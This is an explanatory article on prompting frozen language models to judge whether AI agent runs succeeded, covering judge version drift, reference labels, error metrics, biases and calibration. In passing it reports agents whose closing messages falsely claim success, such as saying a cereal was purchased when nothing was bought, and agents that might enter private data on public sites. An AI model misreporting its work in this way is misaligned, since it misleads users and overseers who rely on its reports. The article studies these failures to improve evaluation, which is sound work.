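# Prompting a language model to judge whether an AI agent completed its task

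## Agent runs, frozen judges and the measures of a verdict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files, querying a database or writing to a customer. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. People can check whether an agent completed its task, but this takes time and money, and a developer who tries several agents on a few hundred tasks soon has thousands of attempts to check. A common substitute is to give the record of the attempt to another general-purpose language model, the judge, and ask for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The simplest way to ask is a direct prompt, which supplies the task and the record and requests only the verdict. The judge's designers don't train it for this job and control only the wording of the prompt and which parts of the record it includes.

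On a test website, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent puts a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs in the cart, tells the user that it has found the cereal, and stops without buying anything, so the attempt failed. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, gave this attempt to a judge that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the judge's answer was that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal.

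The record of such an attempt is a trajectory, or run. Lù and colleagues define it for web agents as follows. At step *i* the agent receives an observation *o*ᵢ, which contains a screenshot of the browser and two text versions of the page's structure. It writes some reasoning *r*ᵢ and picks an action *a*ᵢ. The browser engine *B* executes the action and produces the next observation, *o*ᵢ₊₁ = *B*(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). The trajectory is the whole sequence:

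T = { o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ }

A reply to the user counts as an action. The definition applies to other agents with little change. For a coding agent, the actions are commands and the observations are their output. In the cereal run, the full sequence is enough to show the failure, because the instruction contains the word "buy" and no action places an order. But a judge seldom reads the full sequence. Its input may be only a list of actions, or a summary written by another model.

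### What "frozen" means

A frozen judge is a language model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed since its developer released it. Researchers can rewrite its prompt, but if they train it further on runs with known outcomes, it is no longer frozen.

Anyone who has downloaded a judge's weights can freeze it by keeping the file, but many judges run on a provider's servers, where users can only request a model by name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared nine providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that users can pin to one fixed snapshot of a model, and only two published a central list of the snapshots their general names currently pointed to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while changing the underlying model several times. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026),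 the company pointed "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026. If a study calls its judge by such a name, the judge can change partway through even if nobody edits the code.

Pinning the model name removes most of this risk. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change, but the software around the model can, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic expects these changes to cause only minor differences in behaviour, but the effects of such changes are not always minor for a judge that reads screenshots. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

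Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of changing a judge's weights by replacing three open-weight judges with their next versions while keeping the prompt the same. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals, so the effect sizes may not hold for agent runs. Qwen 3.6 scored about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and selecting the top 30% by its scores instead of its predecessor's changed 59% of the selection. It still wrote a rationale specific to each proposal, so someone sampling its explanations might not have noticed the change.

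A frozen judge also does not always give the same verdict on the same input. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, sent 100 code patches to three judges a second time with the same prompt, and 86% to 91% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. The test cannot distinguish mismatches caused by random sampling of the judge's text from those caused by changes on the provider's side. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that reruns on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat answers, flipped the result on 5.16% of items with one pinned version of Claude Sonnet and on 14.71% with an adjacent version.

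### Three kinds of reference label

Checking a judge requires a reference label to compare its verdict with. The label comes from experts who read the run, from a test suite, or from the final state of the agent's environment.

Experts can weigh details that no program was written to check, but they disagree with each other. Lù and colleagues used six annotators who all did research on web agents, and when two of them labelled the same runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two to four graduate students label each run of a phone agent. Their average pairwise agreement was 88.4%, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In both studies, two annotators disagreed on roughly one run in nine, so a judge's agreement with a single annotator is hard to interpret if it is much higher than the annotators' agreement with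 each other.

Test suites are the usual reference for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, an agent's patch counts as a solution if the project's tests pass. Those tests can miss errors. One issue asks for a change in how the web framework Django gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches that don't convert the password to text passed it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones.

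Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has some tests that are too strict and others that are too weak, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Adding tests to catch more wrong solutions can also cause correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks in which their own new tests required some peculiarity of the official patch, and had to revise or remove those tests before the main evaluation.

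The environment's final state is the third source. A rule-based checker, a program written for the particular task, could search the shop's records for an order of the right cereal without relying on the agent's closing message. Such a check doesn't cover how the agent reached the outcome. In τ-bench, agents serve customers under a written policy that tells them not to call a tool and answer the customer in the same turn. The reward depends on the final database, so an agent that repeatedly breaks this rule can still get full marks. Checkers that compare the agent's answer with a stored one can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If an agent is asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine and replies with a full sentence that names Acadia National Park, a rule that requires an exact match with those three words marks it wrong.

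When a verdict and a reference label disagree, the label may be wrong. Li had a separate model, GPT-5.5, re-examine such cases among coding patches, using the official solution as a reference. It disputed the test result for 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and for 49.1% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. Where judges and tests agreed, it disputed about 3%. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, so these figures suggest errors in the tests but don't prove them.

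### Measuring the verdicts

If 300 of 1,000 runs succeeded according to the reference label, the base rate, or share of successes, is 30%. A judge with a recall of 80% accepts, or calls correct, 80% of the successful runs, which is 240. If its false acceptance rate is 15%, it also accepts 15% of the 700 failed runs, which is 105. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, here 240 out of 345, or about 70%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label. The judge correctly accepts 240 runs and correctly rejects 595, so its accuracy is 83.5%.

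If the same judge grades a harder set, in which only 100 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, its recall and false acceptance rate stay the same.

| | Judge, 30% successful | Judge, 10% successful | Always "incorrect", 10% successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 240 | 80 | 0 |
| Failures accepted | 105 | 135 | 0 |
| Successes rejected | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Failures rejected | 595 | 765 | 900 |
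| Recall | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Precision | 69.6% | 37.2% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0 |

Precision drops to 37%, so most of the runs that the judge accepts are failures. Accuracy meanwhile goes up by a point. A "judge" that answers "incorrect" every time, without reading anything, beats it with 90%. The cause is plain in the formula for precision. With base rate *p*, recall *R* and false acceptance rate *F*,

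precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

and as *p* shrinks, the failures that supply the second term in the denominator swamp the successes.

Low base rates occur in the data of Lù and colleagues, where experts judged that four agents, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, succeeded on 17% to 33% of all tasks. On the tasks in AssistantBench, which use real websites, the agents succeeded 0% to 14.8% of the time. Stronger agents or easier tasks raise the rate. The coding agents that Li studied solved 20.0% to 77.6% of their issues. In the phone-agent benchmark, 52.8% of runs succeeded, and at that rate the judge in the table would have a precision of about 86%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

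Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that two raters would reach by accepting runs at random, each at its own overall rate, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the first column, the judge accepts 34.5% of runs and the reference label accepts 30%, so *p*ₑ = 0.345 × 0.30 + 0.655 × 0.70 = 0.562, and κ = (0.835 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562), or 0.62. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a judge that always answers "incorrect" gets 0. The experts' 89.3% agreement on web runs corresponds to a kappa of 0.78, by Li's calculation. Kappa still changes with the base rate, as the table shows. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of failures that the judge rejects, so it does not depend on the base rate. It is 82.5% for this judge on both sets and 50% for the constant answer. Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision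 and recall.

Which error matters depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, both do, because false acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it. The judge in the table would give a success rate of 34.5% when the true rate is 30%, and 21.5% when it is 10%. Comparing two agents by such scores is harder still, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. When the verdict decides whether the agent tries again, a false acceptance leaves the task unfinished, while a false rejection wastes an attempt and may do harm if the agent buys the cereal twice. Developers also use verdicts to select successful runs as training data. Lù and colleagues prioritize precision for this use because every false acceptance trains the agent on a failed run, whereas a false rejection only shrinks the data set. They reason similarly about reinforcement learning, where the verdict serves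 as the reward and false acceptances therefore reward failure.

A judge that returns a probability of success lets its user trade false acceptances against false rejections by moving the acceptance threshold. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares several judges on the same 292 web runs, 32% of them successful, with the threshold at 0.5. A small decision model called Kev-4B had a recall of 88.0% and a precision of 65.3%, which implies that it accepted about 22% of the failed runs. The generative language models had a higher precision, 77% to 89%, but a recall of only 35% to 65%. For filtering training data, the higher precision is worth the loss of 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

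## From comparing chat answers to judging agent runs

Prompts for judging agent runs grew out of prompts for grading chatbots. Lù and colleagues trace the idea to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no single correct answer for a program to check, and human ratings are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human raters.

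### Grading chat answers

The prompt can take three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many chatbots, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if someone replaces the judge model.

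To measure how often model judges agree with people, Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers. GPT-4's pairwise choices matched a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. These percentages exclude ties, as well as pairs on which GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places, which left 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The well-known figure of "over 80%" therefore describes how often GPT-4 and a person prefer the same answer when both have a clear preference, not how well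 GPT-4 can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

The same researchers tested for several biases, including position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar answers, and showed every pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30.0%. Anthropic's Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. This was partly a bias towards the name "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the paired answers apart. To counter position bias, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

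"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested judges for verbosity bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the reworded list was inserted before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%.

Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for answers it wrote. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to establish the bias.

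GPT-4 also made errors when grading math answers that it did not make when solving the same problem. In one problem, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. When asked to solve it, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. When grading two answers, it listed the three amounts correctly but added them up to $295, matching the wrong answer, which it approved. Across 20 trials with the default prompt, it approved a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, although it often copied the mistake into its own solution. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then adding that solution to the grading prompt, reduced it to 3.

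### What changes for agents

A judge of agent runs usually reads a single run and decides whether it succeeded. Leniency largely cancels out in a pairwise comparison because it applies to both answers, but it raises the reported success rate when the judge rules on one run at a time. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), three models judged the runs of the same web agent. GPT-4o accepted 63.0% of them, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that reads images) accepted 57.1%, and Claude 3 Opus accepted 55.1%.

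A chat answer is complete in itself, but the evidence about an agent's run can lie in any of its steps, or in a step the agent left out. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest product may name a cheap one already on the screen without sorting the results first. The last screenshot confirms that the product and its price are real, so the judge has to notice that the agent never sorted the results. Zheng and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in two-turn conversations. GPT-4 had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier answer when they split a conversation across two prompts, and it did much better when they put the whole conversation in one. Fitting everything into one prompt is harder for a long run with a screenshot at every step.

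In chat, the judge sees the finished product. An agent's product is often a change somewhere else, such as an order in a shop's database, and the judge may see only indirect signs of it. An agent's actions can also have effects that nobody asked for. He et al. warn that a web agent might enter private information on a public website. Such an agent can still return the right answer, and a judge that reads only the answer and the last screen cannot detect what happened earlier.

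The agent also describes its own work in its closing message, and that description can be false. A judge might accept a false description much as GPT-4 adopted a wrong total in the bookshop problem, even though it could calculate the correct one. Solving the problem independently worked well for arithmetic, but a judge of agent runs would have to operate the website to do the same.

Of the biases Zheng and colleagues tested, position bias does not apply to a verdict on one run because there is no second run to prefer, though it can return if a developer asks the judge to compare two runs. Verbosity bias may carry over, since a long and detailed closing message could make a failed run look successful. But the failure rates from the padded lists don't apply to verdicts on single runs, because they measure a preference between two versions of an answer. A comparable test for agents would lengthen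 the closing message, keep the actions the same and count how many verdicts change.

Self-enhancement bias can carry over whenever the agent and the judge run on the same model. He and colleagues built their agent on each of three models and had each model judge all three agents:

| Judge | Runs accepted, agent on GPT-4V | Runs accepted, agent on Claude 3 Opus | Runs accepted, agent on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
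| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Every judge gave the highest success rate to the agent that ran on its own model. For GPT-4V and GPT-4o the margin was under two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Claude 3 Opus put its own agent 6.5 points ahead of the next one, while the other two judges ranked the Claude agent last. This is better evidence of self-preference than the chat data gave, but people had labelled only one agent's runs, so the true success rates of the other two are unknown.

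### The first two judges of agent runs

He et al. published their judge in January 2024, along with a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Prices and search results change, and many of the tasks are open-ended, so only 22.3% had an answer stable enough to store as the correct one. Most of the benchmark therefore could not be checked by exact match.

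The judge, GPT-4V, receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots of the run. It does not receive the list of actions, although the human labellers saw every action and every screenshot. GPT-4V explains its reasoning and then answers "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". If a task has two parts, the run counts as a failure if the agent fails either one.

The prompt also tells the judge to trust the screenshots over the agent's own answer when the two conflict, but to believe the answer about anything the screenshots don't show. The first rule protects against some false claims. The second gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, and it matters most when the judge sees few screenshots, because more of the answer then goes unchecked. On 300 tasks, the judge agreed with the human labels 75.3% of the time when it saw one screenshot and 85.3% when it saw all of them. Some of the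 remaining disagreement may come from the tasks themselves. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a later revision of the benchmark, reports ambiguous wording in the original tasks and 95.9% agreement between annotators under rewritten guidelines.

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Web Agents* (April 2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues gave their judge different evidence: the instruction, the whole list of actions, the agent's reply and only the last screenshot. Earlier screenshots had not improved the verdicts in preliminary experiments, and the researchers suspected that the models of the time could not handle such long inputs. Since the judge sees the actions, it can detect a missing one. In the prompt, the researchers give the example of an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without first sorting them by number of searches, and warn that such a run has probably failed.

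Pan and colleagues dealt with the agent's own claims by sorting tasks into types. If the user wants information, the agent's reply must contain it. If the user wants to reach a certain page or change some content, the judge should ignore the reply and look at the actions and the final page. If the judge follows this instruction, an agent should gain nothing by falsely reporting that it changed a setting.

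The researchers built this judge in two versions. One gives the screenshot directly to GPT-4V. The other uses a captioning model to describe the screenshot in text, then gives that description to a language model that cannot see images. Open-weight captioning models described screenshots poorly, so the researchers trained one, Qwen-VL, on 1,263 screenshots with detailed descriptions. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and the researchers corrected or removed the ones with apparent errors. They did not train the model that gives the verdict in this version, which was either GPT-4 or the open-weight Mixtral.

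The captioning model does not receive the user's instruction. When Pan and colleagues included it, the model was more likely to describe things that were relevant to the task but not on the screen. However, a caption written without the instruction may omit details that matter to the task. In one run, the caption left out the driving time that the user had asked about and gave the public transport time as the driving time. GPT-4V read the same screenshot correctly.

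### Accuracy compared with always answering "failure"

Pan and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of runs. The first came from an agent built on GPT-4 attempting tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Each task has its own rule-based checker. The second came from three agents and human demonstrators attempting 120 phone tasks from the Android-in-the-Wild dataset, and people supplied the reference labels for these runs.

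| Judge | Accuracy on WebArena | Accuracy on Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, direct | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captions read by GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captions read by Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Always "failure" | 85.6% | 79.0% |

The last row follows from the base rates. The WebArena agent succeeded on 14.4% of tasks, so always answering "failure" would have been right 85.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models. When Pan and colleagues reran the agent, it succeeded on 15.6% of tasks, and at that rate always answering "failure" would still be more accurate than the models.

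If a judge is less accurate than always answering "failure", its precision is below 50%. The two give the same answer on every run the judge rejects, so their accuracy differs only because of the runs it accepts. Among those, the judge is right about the successes and the constant answer is right about the failures. A judge with lower accuracy must therefore have accepted more failures than successes.

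The accuracy figures also put a tighter limit on precision. GPT-4V misjudged 19.4% of the WebArena runs. Its precision would be highest if it had accepted every success and all its errors were false acceptances. Even then, its precision would be 14.4 / (14.4 + 19.4), or 43%. The same calculation gives at most 45% for GPT-4 with captions and 36% for Mixtral with captions. Most of the runs that each judge accepted were therefore failures, according to the checkers.

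The checkers are not always right. *WebArena Verified* describes auditing all 812 tasks and repairing misaligned checks, and *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports successes that the checkers had missed, so some of the judges' apparent false acceptances may have been correct. Pan and colleagues also read a sample of the judges' errors. They attributed about half of the errors by judges using GPT-4 or GPT-4V to faulty reasoning, and about 30% to ambiguity in the task or in what counted as success. In one case, every judge accepted an attempt to copy a code repository although an error message on the screen showed that it had failed. The reasoning was also wrong in about 10% of the cases where the verdict was right.

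On Android, all three judges in the table did better than always answering "failure". People judged that the three agents succeeded on 5.0%, 0.8% and 14.2% of the tasks and that the human demonstrators succeeded on 64.2%, for an average of about 21%. The judges' advantage depends on this mix of agent and human runs. About three quarters of the successful runs came from the human demonstrators. On the three agents' runs alone, always answering "failure" would have been right 93.3% of the time.

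The judges also accepted only 45.8% to 55.0% of the human demonstrations, so they understated the success rate of the best performer by 9 to 18 percentage points. They still ranked the four performers in the same order as the human labels. The dataset's standard score, which measures how often an agent predicts the next action in a human demonstration, reversed the order of the two weakest agents.

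### Retries and training data

A judge that gives every run the same verdict can't help a developer choose which runs to keep or repeat, but a judge with lower accuracy may still help. Pan and colleagues tested this on WebArena with Reflexion, a method in which an agent that has failed writes down what went wrong and tries again. The judge decided whether the agent had failed, and the agent was allowed up to three rounds. The agent's success rate was 15.6% without retries and rose to about 20% with GPT-4V as the judge, a relative gain of 29%. When Mixtral judged from captions, the relative gain was 16%. The retries needed no rule-based checkers, although the researchers used WebArena's checkers to measure the final success rates.

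A false acceptance only cost the agent a chance to retry. After a false rejection, the agent had to repeat a task that it had already completed, and Pan and colleagues report that the new attempt nearly always failed. Suppose that the agent succeeds with probability *p*, that a retry after a real failure succeeds with probability *s*, and that a retry after a real success always fails. With recall *R* and false acceptance rate *F*, the success rate after one round of retries is

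*p*′ = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)*s*

The judge helps if *p*′ is greater than *p*, which means that

*s* > *p*(1 − *R*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *F*))

Suppose *p* = 15.6% and a judge has a recall of 80% and a false acceptance rate of 20%. Its accuracy is 80%, close to that of GPT-4V. It wrongly rejects 3.1% of all runs and correctly rejects 67.5%, so retries help overall if more than 4.6% of them turn a failure into a success. Always answering "failure" has a higher accuracy, 84.4%, but it makes the agent repeat every successful run, so retries help overall only if *s* is above 18.5%.

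The low base rate therefore hurts the judge's precision but helps in this use, because there are few successful runs for the judge to wrongly reject. The risk is greater for a stronger agent. If the agent succeeds 76.2% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, more than 80% of the retries after real failures must succeed for retrying to help. The web agent in *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents* started at that same rate and improved to 81.24% on part of the WebVoyager benchmark by using an automatic validator to correct itself. This gain suggests that the validator rejected few successful runs or that the agent could often repeat a success.

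Pan and colleagues also used a judge to select training data for CogAgent, an agent trained on very little iOS data. They collected 737 of its runs on 80 iOS tasks. The captioning version with Mixtral rated each step rather than the run as a whole, and the researchers trained the agent only on steps rated as making progress towards the goal or completing it. People agreed with the ratings for 43 of 50 sampled steps.

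The agent completed 8 of 52 test tasks before this training and 14 afterwards. Training on all of the collected steps, without selection, raised the number to 11, so the judge's selection accounts for three of the six additional tasks, too few to be sure of its effect. A larger experiment on Android gives better evidence that selection helps. The agent there completed 15 of 96 tasks at the start. Over three training runs each, it averaged 18.9 after training on unselected steps and 26.0 after training on selected ones.

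This kind of training can tolerate some wrong ratings. The selected data still contain bad steps, but if the judge removes bad steps more often than good ones, the agent learns from data with a higher share of good steps than it originally produced.

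## Asking directly whether a run was correct

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to test judges on 516 labelled runs. The direct prompt for office tasks, such as moving a picture on a slide, begins with the user's instruction and the trajectory. It then tells the judge to be neutral and impartial, and defines success loosely: the judge should consider whether the agent followed logical steps and achieved the intended goal, and should look for errors. Finally, it tells the judge to write an analysis and end with TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets. A small program called a parser records that word as the verdict.

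The definition of success leaves the most room for disagreement. The direct prompt does not specify whether a run should pass if the agent reaches the goal by a clumsy route, or makes a mistake and corrects it later. Shi and colleagues told a tool-using judge, which can inspect the finished document itself, to go by the final result, accept any method that achieves it and disregard mistakes that the agent later corrected. The two judges therefore used different definitions of success, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap between their scores. The direct prompt is stricter for tasks with files and databases, where the judge must fail a run if any requirement is unmet, if the output format departs from the specification or if the agent added anything extra.

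### What counts as success

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) defines success for each kind of task. A coding agent succeeds if it implements every requirement that the issue states or implies and breaks nothing else in the repository. An agent working in a company's software must achieve the user's main objective, keep the system's records consistent and comply with its policies. Without such a definition, a judge might demand well-documented code when the user only wanted a bug fixed. King and colleagues gave the same definitions to every judge they prompted for a verdict or a confidence level, so their results do not show how much the definitions helped.

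Partial success is easy to misjudge. On SkillsBench, a set of long tasks, the checker can give partial marks, but King and colleagues count anything below full marks as failure. Suppose a prompt asks only whether the agent achieved the main goal, and the agent produced nine of ten required files. A judge could reasonably answer yes, but that answer would count as a false acceptance because the reference label is failure.

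Some tasks should end in a refusal. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a run from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation against the airline's rules. The agent correctly refuses. A judge that checks only whether the customer got the cancellation would reject this run and accept one in which the agent broke the rules. The prompt therefore has to include the policy and make clear that a justified refusal is a success. Impossible tasks, such as ordering a product that the shop does not sell, need a similar instruction.

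Enforcing a policy can also make the judge disagree with the reference label. τ-bench can give full marks to runs that break its written policy, so a judge that enforces the whole policy will reject those runs and appear too strict. In one of King and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system does not allow. After the system rejected the attempt, the agent corrected the status and finished the task. The benchmark counted the run as a success, but the judge put the chance that the agent had complied with policy at 10%. King and colleagues attribute the low score to the judge's list of evidence, which omitted the correction. Their definition also leaves open whether a blocked attempt is a violation.

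The task can also be ambiguous. In one AJ-Bench task, a user asks an agent to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The agent left one copy of each file in place, but the benchmark's checker requires every copy to be moved. A tool-using judge considered both readings, called the agent's "defensible and consistent" and accepted the run. This counts as an error under the benchmark's label, although some users would have wanted what the agent did.

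Prompt designers also have to decide what the judge should do when the evidence is inconclusive. He and colleagues told their judge to believe the agent about anything the screenshots did not show. For search tasks, Shi and colleagues have the judge check single items from an agent's answer and mark any claim it cannot verify as 0. King and colleagues ask for a percentage and suggest 50% as a reference point when evidence is missing. These choices can matter as much as the judge's ability. If a judge cannot tell what happened in 10% of the runs, switching from the first rule to the second lowers the reported success rate by ten percentage points. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a system whose judging agents may abstain instead.

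### Finding the verdict in the judge's answer

A judge can reach the right conclusion and the wrong verdict may still be recorded. One AJ-Bench task asked an agent to find a mathematics paper and rename its file to "answer.html". The agent read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge confirmed that the file did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was PASS. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the parser picked up an earlier output.

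Parsing errors are easy to introduce. The judge used by He and colleagues answers "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS", so a parser that searches for "SUCCESS" matches both. Searching for "correct" also matches "incorrect". A judge that reasons first may write "PASS" while describing what the run needs, then fail the run. Putting the verdict at the very end of the message in an unusual format, such as the double brackets, avoids most of these problems.

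The developer still needs a rule for answers that contain no verdict. Counting them as "incorrect" lowers the success rate. Dropping them can bias it, because a judge may be more likely to reach its length limit before giving a verdict on long runs, which may also be harder.

### Ratings, stated confidence, votes and token probabilities

The judge in AJ-Bench returns only a 0 or 1 for search tasks, but for office tasks it writes an analysis before its verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so an analysis can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

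When the judge can give only two answers, a run it barely accepts looks the same as one it accepts with high confidence. A graded answer preserves this difference. NNetNav, a method for producing training data for web agents, has a model rate each run from 1 to 5 and accepts the run if the rating reaches a threshold. King and colleagues tested two other formats. In one, the judge gives its confidence as a percentage. In the other, it gives a true-or-false verdict ten times, and the share of "true" verdicts is used as its confidence score.

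Token probabilities provide a graded answer without asking the judge for a number. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities. Let *a* and *b* be the log-probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" at the point where the verdict is due. Then

p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

is the probability of "correct" when these are the only two options. If *a* = −0.4 and *b* = −1.6, the two probabilities are 0.67 and 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.13. This gives *p* = 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20), or about 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "correct". With a threshold of 0.8, it is "incorrect", although the judge and the run are the same.

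The right threshold depends on how bad it is to accept a failed run. King and colleagues use a decision rule in which accepting a successful run gains 1 and accepting a failed run loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so accepting is worthwhile only if the probability of success is at least *t*. For *t* = 0.8, the loss is 4. Accepting the run in the example would be worth 0.77 − 4 × 0.23 = −0.15 on average, so it is better not to accept it.

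A model may split "incorrect" into several tokens, so single letters or digits are safer labels. Having the judge write an analysis before its verdict also changes the meaning of *p*. Once the judge has written that the run failed, "incorrect" is almost certain to follow, so *p* will usually be close to 0 even if the evidence was doubtful.

### Calibration and ranking

The calculation with a threshold of 0.8 works only if 0.77 means what it appears to mean. A judge is calibrated if, among the runs to which it gives a probability of about 77%, about 77% succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the runs into groups *B*ₘ by confidence, takes the gap between the mean confidence and the share of successes in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

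ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A judge can have a low ECE without being able to tell good runs from bad ones. If 30% of runs succeed, a judge that answers "30%" every time has an ECE of zero. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a judge ranks runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Answering "30%" every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A judge that gives every successful run 99% and every failed run 98% therefore has an AUROC of 1, even though its scores for the failed runs are far too high.

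Reducing a graded score to a binary verdict can lower a judge's AUROC. If a judge returns only verdicts, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, (1 + *R* − *F*)/2, where *R* is its recall and *F* is its false acceptance rate. In the earlier example, with a recall of 80% and a false acceptance rate of 15%, this is 0.825. That judge gives both runs the same verdict in 29% of the pairs of one successful and one failed run, and each of these ties counts as half a point. If the verdicts came from a graded score, that score could rank many of these pairs correctly.

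How well a judge ranks runs can vary widely between agents. Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the success of four agents on τ²-bench. Across the agents, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 on the airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.90 on the retail tasks. The airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, but ranges this wide make it risky to assume that an AUROC measured on one agent will hold for another.

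### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King and colleagues tested ways of estimating the probability that a run succeeded, using 2,094 runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were the harder issues from SWE-bench Verified, company software workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym, and tasks from SkillsBench. The agents succeeded on 73.3%, 39.2% and 48.9% of these, respectively. The judges were the open-weight Qwen-3.8 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

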